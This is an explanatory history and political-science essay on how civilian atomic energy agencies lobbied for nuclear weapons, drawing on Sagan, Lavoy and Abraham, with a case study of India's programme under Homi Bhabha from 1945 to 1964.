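# Civilian atomic energy establishments as domestic lobbies for nuclear weapons

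## What civilian atomic energy agencies did and where their work overlapped with weapons

An atomic energy establishment is a state's civilian nuclear agency together with its laboratories, staff and leadership. Dozens of governments set one up in the decades after the Second World War to do research, train scientists and eventually generate electricity. Some also became lobbies for nuclear weapons, with their scientists and officials pressing ministers to build a bomb, or at least to fund work that would bring one within reach. Others followed their politicians' lead, lost the argument or opposed the bomb. Such lobbying was possible because civil and military nuclear work share materials, plants and people.

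### Fission and the two bomb materials

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it grow until the material blows apart.

Very few materials can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Obtaining one of them is the most important and most difficult step toward a first bomb, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019). Weapons now deployed use two of these materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

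Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only seven are uranium-235. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Specialists call uranium "highly enriched" when it is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was about 80 per cent.

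A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and most of the separation is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. If a plant kept all seven, it would have to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4 per cent uranium-235, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but the proportion is a fair guide.

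Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays, so every reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A state must reprocess the fuel before it can use the plutonium in a weapon, but reprocessing also has civil uses, since plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel.

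The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that specialists generally regard reactors with graphite or heavy water as the best sources of weapons plutonium. Both substances slow neutrons, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. A state with such a reactor and a reprocessing plant can therefore make weapons plutonium without enriching uranium. The more common light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched fuel, also make plutonium that can be used in weapons.

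### Why governments created special agencies

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to plants that separate plutonium. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected the terms. After that, as Rosenthal and colleagues put it, nuclear programmes developed in a decentralised world, and each state set its own policy.

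The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946, after debating whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Civilians ran the commission, with advice from a committee of the armed services, but its duties included producing nuclear weapons. Congress also made it the sole owner of nearly all plants for producing bomb material and put it in charge of a new class of secret information. In 1954 Congress told it to promote and license a private nuclear industry as well. The commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1975, when critics of this conflict of interest got the two jobs separated.

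Few other governments initially wanted their agencies to make bombs, but many of the same reasons for having a special agency applied. The materials were hazardous and strategically valuable, much of the knowledge was secret, and private firms did not yet have much to sell. Foreign help mostly passed between governments, so a state that wanted it needed a body to choose trainees, sign for fuel and run the reactor. As a result, one organisation often had most of a country's nuclear specialists and equipment, and ministers depended on its advice.

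### Atoms for Peace

Until 1954 American law barred cooperation with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. President Dwight Eisenhower announced a change of course on 8 December 1953 in his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (Eisenhower Library). He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in "power-starved areas of the world". The speech did not offer reactors or training courses. It also did not mention safeguards, as *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport 2022) points out.

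The United States made its practical offer through a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and the agreements it then signed with one country after another. The earliest agreements provided research reactors and uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. Later ones added power reactors and their fuel, and in some cases highly enriched uranium for research reactors. The United States also supplied significant quantities of plutonium for research on breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume.

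American motives were mixed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributes the change to Soviet progress in nuclear weapons and to commercial competition from Canada and Britain. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, treats the peaceful atom as a tool of early Cold War foreign policy. Officials also expected the aid to slow the spread of weapons, because a country with cheap American fuel and reactors would have less reason to develop its own. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that this mostly proved correct, but note the objection that American-trained scientists later explored weapons in several countries, including India and Pakistan.

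The programme grew quickly. By October 1960 the United States had 41 agreements in force with 39 countries, according to a progress report that James Lay sent to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). It had also committed to 22 grants for research reactors, normally $350,000 each. Most recipients spent many times the grant on their new facilities. In Pakistan, the institute around the American-designed reactor eventually cost $6.6 million, of which the grant covered about a twentieth (Leslie 2015, *Pakistan's nuclear Taj Mahal*). Foreign aid could help start an establishment, but the recipient government had to keep funding it. American officials already expected that some countries would have trouble keeping their new reactors fully in use.

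Training reached far more people. The most detailed count is in *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a study by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress. A school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago enrolled 413 foreigners from 44 countries between 1955 and 1960, and its successor took another 256 by 1965. Many more learned on the job at the laboratories of the US Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, where about 13,500 foreign researchers worked between 1955 and early 1977, including 1,367 from India. Almost all of this concerned unclassified science, but at the three laboratories the auditors examined closely, a few dozen foreigners had taken part in research related to reprocessing or enrichment.

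Former Argonne students went on to become chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, director of Egypt's, and director-general of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. GAO concluded that the training's contribution to the spread of weapons could not be accurately estimated, because nobody could establish the intentions of the trainees or their governments. These careers show, however, that the programme helped train the leaders of foreign agencies as well as their technical staff.

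GAO (1980) found that US companies won 86 per cent of power-reactor exports in the non-communist world in 1970–73, but less than half in 1974–79. An agency that disliked one supplier's conditions could increasingly turn to another.

The international agency Eisenhower had proposed was founded in July 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with headquarters in Vienna. Its statute required it to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to verify that its help served no military purpose. It never became the bank of nuclear material he had described, because uranium turned out to be plentiful and most governments preferred to deal directly with a supplier.

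### Safeguards and the treaty bargain

Safeguards are inspections and accounts meant to show that a state has not diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors visit its plants to check that the accounts are correct and complete, in the hope that the risk of early detection will deter diversion. The first American agreements provided for little more than occasional visits by US officials, and the IAEA did not carry out its first inspection until 1962. The rules its board considered in 1960 covered reactors of up to 100 megawatts and left out reprocessing plants, yet India and the Soviet bloc opposed even these. Before 1970 safeguards applied only to particular facilities and materials, usually because a supplier had insisted on them, so a state could run other plants without inspection. An Additional Protocol has given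 inspectors wider access since 1997, but Davenport stresses that states are free to refuse it. Safeguards also cover only material and equipment, so they do not check what an agency's director advises a prime minister to do.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, the parties undertake to share civil nuclear technology as fully as possible, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk in 2023, counts 191 signatories. He considers it a weakness that the treaty allows national enrichment and reprocessing, because a state can keep its promises and still come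 very close to a bomb. Such a state has a weapons option, the ability to build a weapon within a known time without having decided to build one. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa built their first weapons outside the treaty.

### Research programmes and power programmes

A research programme consists of laboratories, trained staff and usually a small reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. It may also include a pilot reprocessing plant. Miller defines a power programme as one that produces electricity from reactors or is building reactors to do so. Power reactors are much larger. Pakistan's research reactor produced 5 megawatts of heat, while the Dresden power station near Chicago, in operation by 1960, produced 180 megawatts of electricity.

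Many countries had the first kind of programme long before the second. According to Lay's figures, neither the United States nor Britain sold a large power reactor abroad in the fifteen months to October 1960. Technical problems and competition from coal and oil had delayed most of the bigger national plans. An atomic energy agency of that period might have a director with access to the head of government, several hundred scientists and a new reactor, and still be years from supplying any electricity.

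A power programme is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a bomb. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada with heavy water from the United States. Conversely, a country can buy light-water reactors and their fuel from abroad and never own an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Miller's definition of a nuclear energy programme excludes states whose agencies have only laboratories and a research reactor. A weak statistical link between power stations and weapons would therefore not show whether research agencies had pressed for the bomb.

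### Means, cover and motive

A civil programme may help a state towards weapons in three ways, which Miller calls means, political cover and motivation. The means are trained staff, reactors, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. They make a weapons programme cheaper to start and easier to finish, so if they matter, states with civil programmes should attempt the bomb more often and succeed more often.

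A civilian nuclear program can provide cover for buying weapons technology. A government that wants a reprocessing plant for weapons can order one by saying it is for generating electricity, and the NPT's promise of peaceful technology makes the order harder for suppliers to refuse. Because this cover helps governments that have already decided to seek weapons, it should increase the number of successful attempts but not the total number of attempts.

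There are two accounts of how a civil programme might affect a state's motive to seek nuclear weapons. One is technological momentum, the claim that having the technology in itself makes a state more likely to seek weapons, even if nobody lobbies for them. In the other, a civil programme creates an organisation with a budget, careers and public standing, and its leaders may come to see a weapons project as a way to gain more of each. If they press for one, they become part of a weapons constituency, meaning the people and organisations inside a state who gain from a weapons programme and argue for it. Miller takes this second account from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who held that a bomb may serve the nuclear establishment's interests whether or not it serves the country's. Inspectors and customs officers can trace plants and purchases, but to find a motive of this kind, a historian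 has to know what scientists and officials asked their governments to do, and why.

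## How an agency can become a lobby for weapons, and how to tell whether it did

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argued that foreign threats explained many nuclear weapons programmes, but that others owed more to domestic interests or to the bomb's value as a symbol. Most policymakers and scholars in the mid-1990s believed that a state would build nuclear weapons if it faced a serious military threat it could not meet any other way, and would not build them without such a threat. Sagan called this view dangerously inadequate. His account of the domestic interests, which he called the domestic politics model, explains how a civilian agency might become a weapons lobby.

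### From laboratory to coalition

In the histories Sagan reviewed, the nuclear establishment commonly appears alongside two other groups that may gain from a bomb: parts of the armed forces (often the air force, sometimes naval officers interested in nuclear propulsion) and politicians whose party or public strongly favours the bomb.

The idea for a weapon often starts in a state laboratory. Scientists there favour the project because the work is technically exciting and brings their institution money and prestige. Someone who has spent ten years learning to separate plutonium may also sincerely believe that the country needs it.

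Before deciding on a bomb, a government also needs scientists to tell it whether its engineers can build one, how long they would take and what it would cost. Ministers who depend on one agency for the answers cannot easily get a second opinion. Sagan therefore treats control of information as an indirect way to control the decision, alongside direct political power.

The scientists then look for allies among military officers. They find some whose responsibilities would grow with the new weapon, or persuade others that they need it. Together they try to win over the rest of the government. They encourage an extreme view of foreign threats, promote politicians who support them, lobby for more military spending, and shape how ministers and legislators see the weapon's benefits and drawbacks.

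A foreign crisis lets the coalition present a project it already has as the answer. Sagan calls weapons programmes "solutions looking for a problem". He does not deny that threats exist, but he thinks officials can interpret them and respond to them in several ways.

Sagan drew much of this from studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union bought weapons during the Cold War. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, large arms industries and competing laboratories. An agency in a country without the bomb has fewer rivals who can check its figures, which should make its advice more influential. But such a country has no officers whose careers already depend on nuclear weapons, so the agency may struggle to find a military sponsor.

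Sagan also admits that there is no well-developed theory of when these coalitions form or become strong enough to win. He calls this a serious weakness that many domestic explanations of foreign policy share. Without such a theory, historians can use his model to decide what to look for, but not to predict which agencies will lobby or succeed. Hindsight can also mislead them, because almost any country that built a bomb had an atomic agency that somebody could later credit or blame.

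### How beliefs about the bomb spread

Peter Lavoy, another political scientist, looks more closely at how advocates win the argument. He developed his account in a study of India from 1947 to 1974, and later applied it more widely in *Nuclear Proliferation Over the Next Decade*. He calls the advocates "nuclear mythmakers", using "myth" to mean a belief, whether true or false, about what nuclear weapons would do for a country.

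The mythmaker first stresses that the country is insecure or has too little standing abroad, and presents nuclear weapons as the best remedy. The mythmaker then argues that the country has the skill and money to build them and can manage the political consequences, links these claims to values and priorities that people already hold, and finally persuades senior decision-makers to act on them.

Lavoy separates beliefs about whether a bomb is desirable from beliefs about whether it is feasible. Desirability covers gains in security and influence, while feasibility covers the technical difficulty, the cost, the reaction of important foreign states and the military's ability to use the weapon. A physicist has no special knowledge of whether a bomb would deter a neighbour, but ministers have good reason to listen when the physicist estimates how long it would take to build. An agency's influence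 should therefore be easiest to find in its estimates of time and cost, such as those that Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, publicised around China's first test in 1964.

Doubts about feasibility can also stop an idea from spreading. Lavoy (2006) gives the example of Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez often promoted the supposed benefits of nuclear weapons. His political, economic and military advisers doubted that the country could build or use them, and the idea did not spread far.

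Opponents can also spread beliefs, for instance that a bomb would make the country less secure. According to Lavoy, which belief prevails depends on how well it fits the country's culture and political priorities, how skilled its advocate is at persuading colleagues and leaders, and whether organisations build it into their missions, budgets and rules. Once they have done so, the belief can outlast the person who introduced it.

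Lavoy gives foreign threats more weight than Sagan does. He regards an acute threat as necessary for a weapons programme, though not sufficient, and finds it hard to imagine an official calling for the bomb without a pressing security problem in mind. His typical advocate believes the country needs the bomb for its security, while Sagan's may mainly want a bigger laboratory. Both kinds of advocate could run the same campaign, so a historian cannot infer the motive from the campaign alone.

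### Scientists who do not need the army

Sagan's coalition usually includes soldiers, but the political scientist Itty Abraham describes how civilian scientists can enter military policy themselves. In *India's "Strategic Enclave"* (1992), he used the term "strategic enclave" for the research institutions and production plants behind India's nuclear and missile programmes. He called them strategic because they produced advanced technology for national security and displayed the country's power and prestige abroad. He called them an enclave because they were legally, organisationally and geographically separate from the rest of the military establishment.

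The enclave also worked differently from India's ordinary defence laboratories. The Defence Research and Development Organisation ran 36 laboratories through a large hierarchy, innovated slowly, and left the country building most of its weapons under foreign licence. The atomic energy bodies had a looser structure, well-defined projects and steady state support. Abraham thinks these differences made the atomic energy bodies more likely to succeed with advanced technology.

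In his account, the rise of the civilian scientists confirmed the army's exclusion from security decisions and left the armed forces as customers for Indian-made weapons. Officers sometimes objected when domestic projects kept them from buying better equipment abroad, or when missiles and nuclear weapons threatened to change their role. The lack of a military sponsor is therefore not evidence that a country had no weapons lobby.

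Abraham (1993), in *Security, Technology and Ideology*, compared such enclaves in Brazil and India between 1945 and 1989. He found that projects succeeded more often when they had close links to civilian technology, either through dual-use equipment or through a civil programme that served as cover. They also depended on political factions that could shield them from public pressure and keep the government united in supporting them. Secrecy and distance from the public thus helped the projects succeed and also made them harder for outsiders to question.

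### Other explanations of the same bomb

Under the security model, states must protect themselves because no higher authority will. When a rival gets nuclear weapons, a strong state builds its own and a weak one seeks protection from a nuclear ally. That protection is always somewhat doubtful, because the ally would risk nuclear retaliation by keeping its promise. Each state that gets the bomb also threatens another, so weapons spread in a chain. The Soviet Union responded to the United States, and Britain and France responded to the Soviet Union. China responded to American threats and later Soviet hostility, India responded to China, and Pakistan responded to India.

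The norms model concerns what a bomb symbolises. Sagan compares weapons to flags, national airlines and Olympic teams, which governments acquire partly because they believe a modern state should have them. In the 1960s a nuclear test could bring prestige, but by the 1990s the NPT had helped make new tests look irresponsible. Sagan attributes much of Ukraine's disarmament to this change. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993, yet parliament voted to join the treaty in 1994 and the last weapons left in 1996. American and European economic pressure also mattered, but Sagan thinks the treaty made that pressure easier to coordinate and for Ukrainians to accept.

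The strong form of technological momentum, in which nuclear research inevitably leads to weapons, fits the record poorly. Sagan reported in 1996 that some 57 states had or were building power or research reactors, and that about 30 had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. As of 2006, Lavoy counted ten states that had ever obtained nuclear weapons capabilities. A weaker form, in which the technology makes weapons more tempting, remains plausible.

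The explanations lead to different expectations about what a historian should find:

| Explanation | Evidence to expect | Likely reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security model | A threat precedes the programme, and defence and foreign ministries help to decide | The threat fades or a reliable ally offers protection |
| Domestic politics model | Advocates are at work before the crisis, and officials disagree about the need for a bomb | The government changes or the advocates lose influence |
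| Norms model | Leaders care more about rank and independence than about military use | Having the bomb comes to look disreputable |
| Technological momentum | Capable states move towards weapons without a campaign | None is obvious |

Public statements rarely help distinguish between these explanations, because good lobbyists will talk about threats and prestige whatever their motive. More than one explanation can also be true. *Why Do States Build*, a paper from the US Air University, treats security, domestic politics and norms as pressures that act on a state at the same time.

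### The realist objection

Realists, who explain state behavior mainly by the need for security, accept that agencies pursue their own interests but argue that this affects only secondary matters. A fight between military services may settle whether a country builds 500 or 1,000 long-range missiles, or prefers submarines to bombers. But realists expect officials to agree soon that they must respond when an enemy acquires nuclear weapons.

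The objection has force partly because Sagan borrowed from studies of such secondary matters. The Cold War laboratories were in countries that had already decided to be nuclear powers, and they competed over which weapons to build. Their success does not show that a civilian agency can bring about the original decision to become a nuclear power.

Still, if realists are right about that decision, states under similar threats should make similar choices unless they have different protection. Sagan tests this against Europe in the 1950s. France built a bomb, while West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland did not, although he judges that most of them faced a Soviet threat at least as great as France did. American protection does not easily explain the difference, because Sagan sees no reason why former enemies or neutrals should have trusted it more than France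 did, and Sweden and Switzerland were outside NATO. India's response to China's 1964 test also fits the realist explanation poorly, since Indian officials did not quickly agree on what to do and India exploded its own device only in 1974.

These cases show that threat alone does not determine whether a state builds nuclear weapons, but they do not all point to lobbying by agencies. Sagan attributes the French bomb mainly to the pursuit of national prestige. He considers India the strongest case for the domestic politics model, but says his evidence there falls short of proof. In *Toward Pokhran II*, Chakma (2005) recognises Bhabha as a standard example of an influential official, but concludes that concern about China, and later Pakistan, played the critical part in turning India's programme towards weapons.

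Sagan also concedes that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that agencies create demand for weapons where no threat exists, but weaker against the idea that they help determine which threatened states build a bomb, and when. For example, a reprocessing plant that may look like a technical detail when an agency requests it may determine, in a crisis ten years later, whether the prime minister has a weapons option.

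### Four questions for the cases

An agency can lobby hard and change nothing. To show that it mattered, a historian needs evidence that it pressed for weapons and that the pressure altered what the government did. Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Who first proposed weapons, or the work that led to them?
2. Did the agency gain from the programme, and had it expected to?
3. Did the agency mislead its leaders or act without their approval?
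4. Would the leaders have made the same decision without it?

The origin of a proposal is easiest to establish when dated documents survive. If scientists were asking for explosives work before the crisis that supposedly justified it, the security explanation is weaker. If the leader asked first, the agency was more likely carrying out a request than lobbying for one. Lavoy describes a clear case of a leader's demand in Libya, where Muammar Qaddafi tried to buy finished weapons from China in the 1970s. Even a dated proposal from an agency, however, may only record what a leader had already requested in private. The content of the proposal also matters, because requests for a reactor, a weapons option and a bomb are different, even if one can lead to another.

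An agency's gains from a weapons programme are weak evidence that it lobbied for one, because almost any agency that builds a bomb will receive more money and staff, even if it acted reluctantly on orders. Evidence that its leaders expected the gains and needed them would be stronger. Sagan argues, for example, that India's nuclear power industry allied itself with supporters of the bomb because cost overruns and safety problems had left it with few other ways to justify its funding. Historians should also look for losses, since foreign suppliers may cut the agency off, or the military may take over the project, as the South African arms organisation Armscor did in 1978.

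Engineers are often too optimistic about projects they want to build, so a low cost estimate does not by itself show that an agency meant to mislead. The evidence of deception is stronger if the agency withheld higher figures, left out major costs it knew about, or kept repeating a figure after other experts had corrected it. A historian also has to ask who kept other officials out of the decision. Scientists may have begun weapons work without telling the prime minister, or the prime minister may have approved the work and chosen not to tell the defence ministry.

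Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agency, so any answer to the fourth question will be uncertain, but comparisons can help. A historian can look for a time when the agency's director changed while the threat stayed much the same, as when Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, ordered a halt to India's preparations for an explosion. The agency probably mattered if policy changes with the director, but political leaders were probably in charge if it changes only with the prime minister. A historian can also look at a country with a similar threat and a weaker agency, although no two countries match closely.

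Lobbying may also have affected some parts of the decision and not others. Without it, a government might still have built a bomb, but five years later, or it might have stopped once it had the ability to build one. An agency that changed the date or the kind of programme had real influence, even if it was not the reason the government wanted a bomb.

### Why memoirs and hero stories are weak evidence

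Leaders who approved a bomb have reason to say the nation needed it. Sagan complains that the security model relies heavily on such statements, and on historians who work backwards from a weapons decision to the threat that "must" have caused it. F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's president, told parliament in 1993 that the arrival of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975 had reinforced the need for a deterrent, but research on explosives had begun in 1971. Before announcing that the programme existed, his government had burned the records of its decisions, which left historians more dependent on what officials chose to tell them.

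Scientists' memoirs have a different bias, because scientists may exaggerate their own importance or insist that they had only peaceful aims. Raja Ramanna, who directed India's early study of a nuclear explosion and became defence minister in 1990, wrote in his autobiography that winning the prime minister's agreement "must have required great persuasion". Ramanna was well placed to know a great deal, but here he was inferring what happened at the meeting rather than reporting what anyone said. Sagan warns against this kind of reasoning but relies on the same book for parts of his Indian history.

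National hero stories make it harder to tell whether an agency lobbied for weapons. India renamed its main nuclear laboratory after Bhabha in 1967, and a country that honours a scientist like this has little reason to dwell on wrong estimates or on colleagues who disagreed. The story of a lone founder also leaves out the politicians who funded the work, so it can make an agency look like the source of a decision that it only carried out.

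Papers written before anyone knew the outcome are more reliable, especially budget requests, competing cost estimates, cabinet minutes and letters from officials who opposed the project. Foreign intelligence reports can help establish dates, but analysts may misjudge who has influence. According to Lavoy, American officials followed Bhabha's campaign closely but underestimated its influence.

Weapons programmes that governments abandoned are harder to study, and historians may not know about all of them. In a later review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), Sagan warned that even basic data about which states started and stopped weapons work may be inaccurate or incomplete. A lobby that lost early may have left no nuclear test, famous scientist or open archive, so the known cases probably make weapons lobbies look more successful than they were.

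## How India's atomic agency gained money, secrecy and independence, 1945–1964

India's atomic energy programme grew out of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, which Homi Bhabha founded in 1945, two years before independence, and led as director. Bhabha had made his name as a physicist at Cambridge. He was on holiday in India when war broke out in 1939, and he stayed. His wealthy Bombay family was related by marriage to the Tatas, who owned one of India's largest business groups, and in March 1944 he asked a Tata charitable trust to pay for a school of physics. *Homi Bhabha Killed a Crow* (Mian, 1998) quotes his promise that once nuclear energy could produce power, India would "not have to look abroad for its experts".

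The older physicists C. V. Raman, a Nobel laureate in Bangalore, and Meghnad Saha, in Calcutta, also had nuclear ambitions. An extract from Jahnavi Phalkey's book *Atomic State* on Scroll.in describes how their laboratories and Bhabha's competed for state support after August 1945. Hiroshima had made nuclear research look vital to a new nation, and the research now cost more than a university could afford. Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar, the chemist who ran the government's research council, helped to ensure that one central laboratory would do the work. In May 1946 a committee chaired by Bhabha chose his laboratory.

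### A commission that answered only to the prime minister

Jawaharlal Nehru, who became prime minister at independence in August 1947, was a friend of Bhabha's and shared his belief that atomic energy could help a poor country catch up with industrial ones. In his *Note on the Organization of Atomic Energy in India*, dated 26 April 1948, Bhabha told Nehru how to organise the work. According to Mukherjee's 2022 study of Bhabha's influence, written for a Cambridge research programme, he argued that India needed a reactor, that its first reactor would need foreign uranium, and that no foreign government would share uranium or know-how unless India could keep secrets. The existing atomic research board had 28 members, which Bhabha thought too many for secret matters. He wanted a body of about three people, "answerable directly to the Prime Minister without any intervening link".

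He got almost exactly that. The Constituent Assembly, then India's legislature, passed the Atomic Energy Act the same month. By August the new Atomic Energy Commission was meeting, with Bhabha as chairman and Bhatnagar and the physicist K. S. Krishnan as members. Nehru told the assembly that secrecy was needed because other countries would otherwise profit from Indian research before India did, and because foreign partners would not cooperate if India published the results.

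Both reasons for secrecy concerned foreigners, but Nehru also kept information from his own ministers. When the finance minister, C. D. Deshmukh, worried about the commission's spending and asked to see a report, Nehru sent him a summary and told him not to show it to anyone. According to Mukherjee, who takes the story from the historian Robert Anderson, only one other minister received the papers.

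The commission soon had bargaining power abroad as well, and Bhabha learned to play foreign suppliers off against one another before Atoms for Peace had delivered any reactors. The beaches of southern India held monazite, a sand rich in thorium, which several governments thought they might need for nuclear fuel. India banned monazite exports and used the ban to bargain for processing plants. A French company agreed in 1949 to build one, and in 1951 the French atomic energy commission agreed to develop a reactor jointly with Bhabha's commission. After India sold small amounts of thorium nitrate to China and Poland in 1953, the United States agreed to buy 230 tons of it, largely to keep it from communist countries.

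In August 1954 a presidential order, which did not need a vote in parliament, created the Department of Atomic Energy and made Bhabha its secretary. From 1958 the department's secretary was automatically also chairman of the commission. Bhabha therefore helped to set atomic policy, ran the department that carried it out and advised the prime minister on whether it was working.

The department's main site was Trombay, on the eastern edge of Bombay, where Bhabha acquired five square kilometres for reactors, laboratories and processing plants. *Homi Bhabha master builder of nuclear India* (Leslie and Chowdhury, 2018) describes how Bhabha kept the government's public works department out by setting up his own civil engineering division. He met Nehru every couple of weeks. By 1959 more than 1,000 scientists and engineers worked at Trombay, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website.

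The atomic energy budget grew twelvefold between 1954 and 1956, and Nehru told parliament that no ministry had ever refused an urgent request from the department. Mukherjee, drawing on George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, puts the agency's share of government research and development in the late 1950s at almost 30 per cent. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive puts it at a third of India's research budget by 1958, but it also relies on Perkovich for much of its Indian history, so its figure may not independently confirm Mukherjee's. The budget kept growing after India lost a border war with China in late 1962. A CIA brief recorded 230 million rupees ($48.3 million) for 1963–64, about 76 per cent more than the year before.

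A new Atomic Energy Act in 1962 strengthened the secrecy by allowing the government to restrict information and close off areas. It also allowed the government to take land for atomic work with little or no compensation, and to block lawsuits over anything officials had done "in good faith" under the Act. Sharma, a critic who visited nuclear facilities in 1978–79, later received an order barring further visits and requiring him to seek clearance before publishing what he had learned. When he challenged the order, officials showed him the 1962 Act.

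Bhabha did not get all the money he asked for under the 1961–66 plan. The Planning Commission, which set the government's investment priorities, resisted his requests, and this made foreign loans for power stations more attractive to him. But the planners could only argue about how much to spend, because hardly anyone outside the department had the information to question what it was building.

### Why a plan for thorium began with plutonium

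Bhabha justified much of this spending with a long-term plan for electricity. India had abundant thorium but, as far as anyone then knew, little uranium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction. When it absorbs a neutron, however, it turns by stages into uranium-233, which can. A country that wants to run reactors on thorium therefore needs another material to supply neutrons at the beginning, and the only suitable one in nature is uranium-235. Bhabha proposed to use India's scarce uranium to start a sequence that would end with thorium:

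1. Reactors fuelled with natural uranium would generate electricity and turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium.
2. Reprocessing plants would separate the plutonium, and a second type of reactor would burn it while turning thorium into uranium-233.
3. Breeder reactors would run on thorium and the uranium-233 they made from it.

Bhabha announced the plan in 1954, and the government formally adopted it in 1958. It gave India a civil reason to make and separate plutonium immediately, although the reactors meant to use it had not been built. Those reactors took far longer than Bhabha expected, and India had still not finished its first full-sized breeder when Mukherjee was writing more than sixty years later.

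The plan may still have been sincere despite the delay, because in the 1950s engineers in several countries expected uranium to run short and breeders to arrive soon. Bhabha also knew that plutonium could be used in bombs. In 1955, as president of the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, he told delegates in Geneva that the growth of nuclear power would leave many countries only "a relatively small step" away from a bomb.

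### CIRUS and Phoenix

Trombay's first reactor, Apsara, started up in 1956. It was a one-megawatt reactor of British design, so it could make only tiny amounts of plutonium. The second reactor, CIRUS, was more important. In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply this 40-megawatt research reactor, modelled on its own NRX reactor at Chalk River, as part of a Commonwealth aid scheme. CIRUS ran on natural uranium. Its name stands for Canada-India Reactor, with "US" for the United States, which supplied the heavy water. Bhabha had known Wilfrid Lewis, the head of the Chalk River laboratory, since they were both at Cambridge.

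Canada asked India to promise that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the two governments agreed on few ways to verify this. The IAEA did not yet exist. According to his biographer Dadabhoy (2023), Bhabha talked the Canadians out of a formal agreement on safeguards for the used fuel. He also had his engineers learn to make the fuel rods, so that Canada could not claim the plutonium as the uranium's supplier. By mid-1964 Indian fuel had replaced the Canadian fuel.

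CIRUS started in 1960, but Bhabha reported to Nehru that when the Canadians handed it over, algae in the cooling system, corrosion and ruptured fuel rods kept it from running above 17 megawatts. It reached full power only in October 1963, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Running at 40 megawatts without stopping, CIRUS would have made a little under 15 kilograms a year, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The real output was lower, but nobody outside the department can say by how much. *Inaccessible archive* (2022) explains that the published figures for the reactor give only a maximum because its shutdown records are secret.

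India needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and Nehru approved one in 1958 under the name Project Phoenix. The next year Bhabha bought engineering designs from Vitro International, an American firm whose parent company had worked on the Hanford plants that made plutonium for American bombs. The United States had declassified much of the technology, and the sale caused little alarm. Indian engineers built the plant themselves, so no foreign supplier could demand inspections. They finished it in early 1964, and it processed its first fuel from CIRUS that May.

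Mukherjee reports Perkovich's argument that Phoenix could handle far more fuel than India's existing or planned reactors would produce, and more plutonium than the country could put to economic use, which suggests a military purpose. Mukherjee gives no figures for the plant's capacity or its expected fuel supply, so the size of the excess is hard to judge. Some of the excess has innocent explanations. A country that expected to build many reactors might reasonably build a large plant early, and the second stage of Bhabha's plan needed a stock of plutonium before it could begin. Phoenix ran at only a fraction of its rated capacity in its first months and suffered an explosion.

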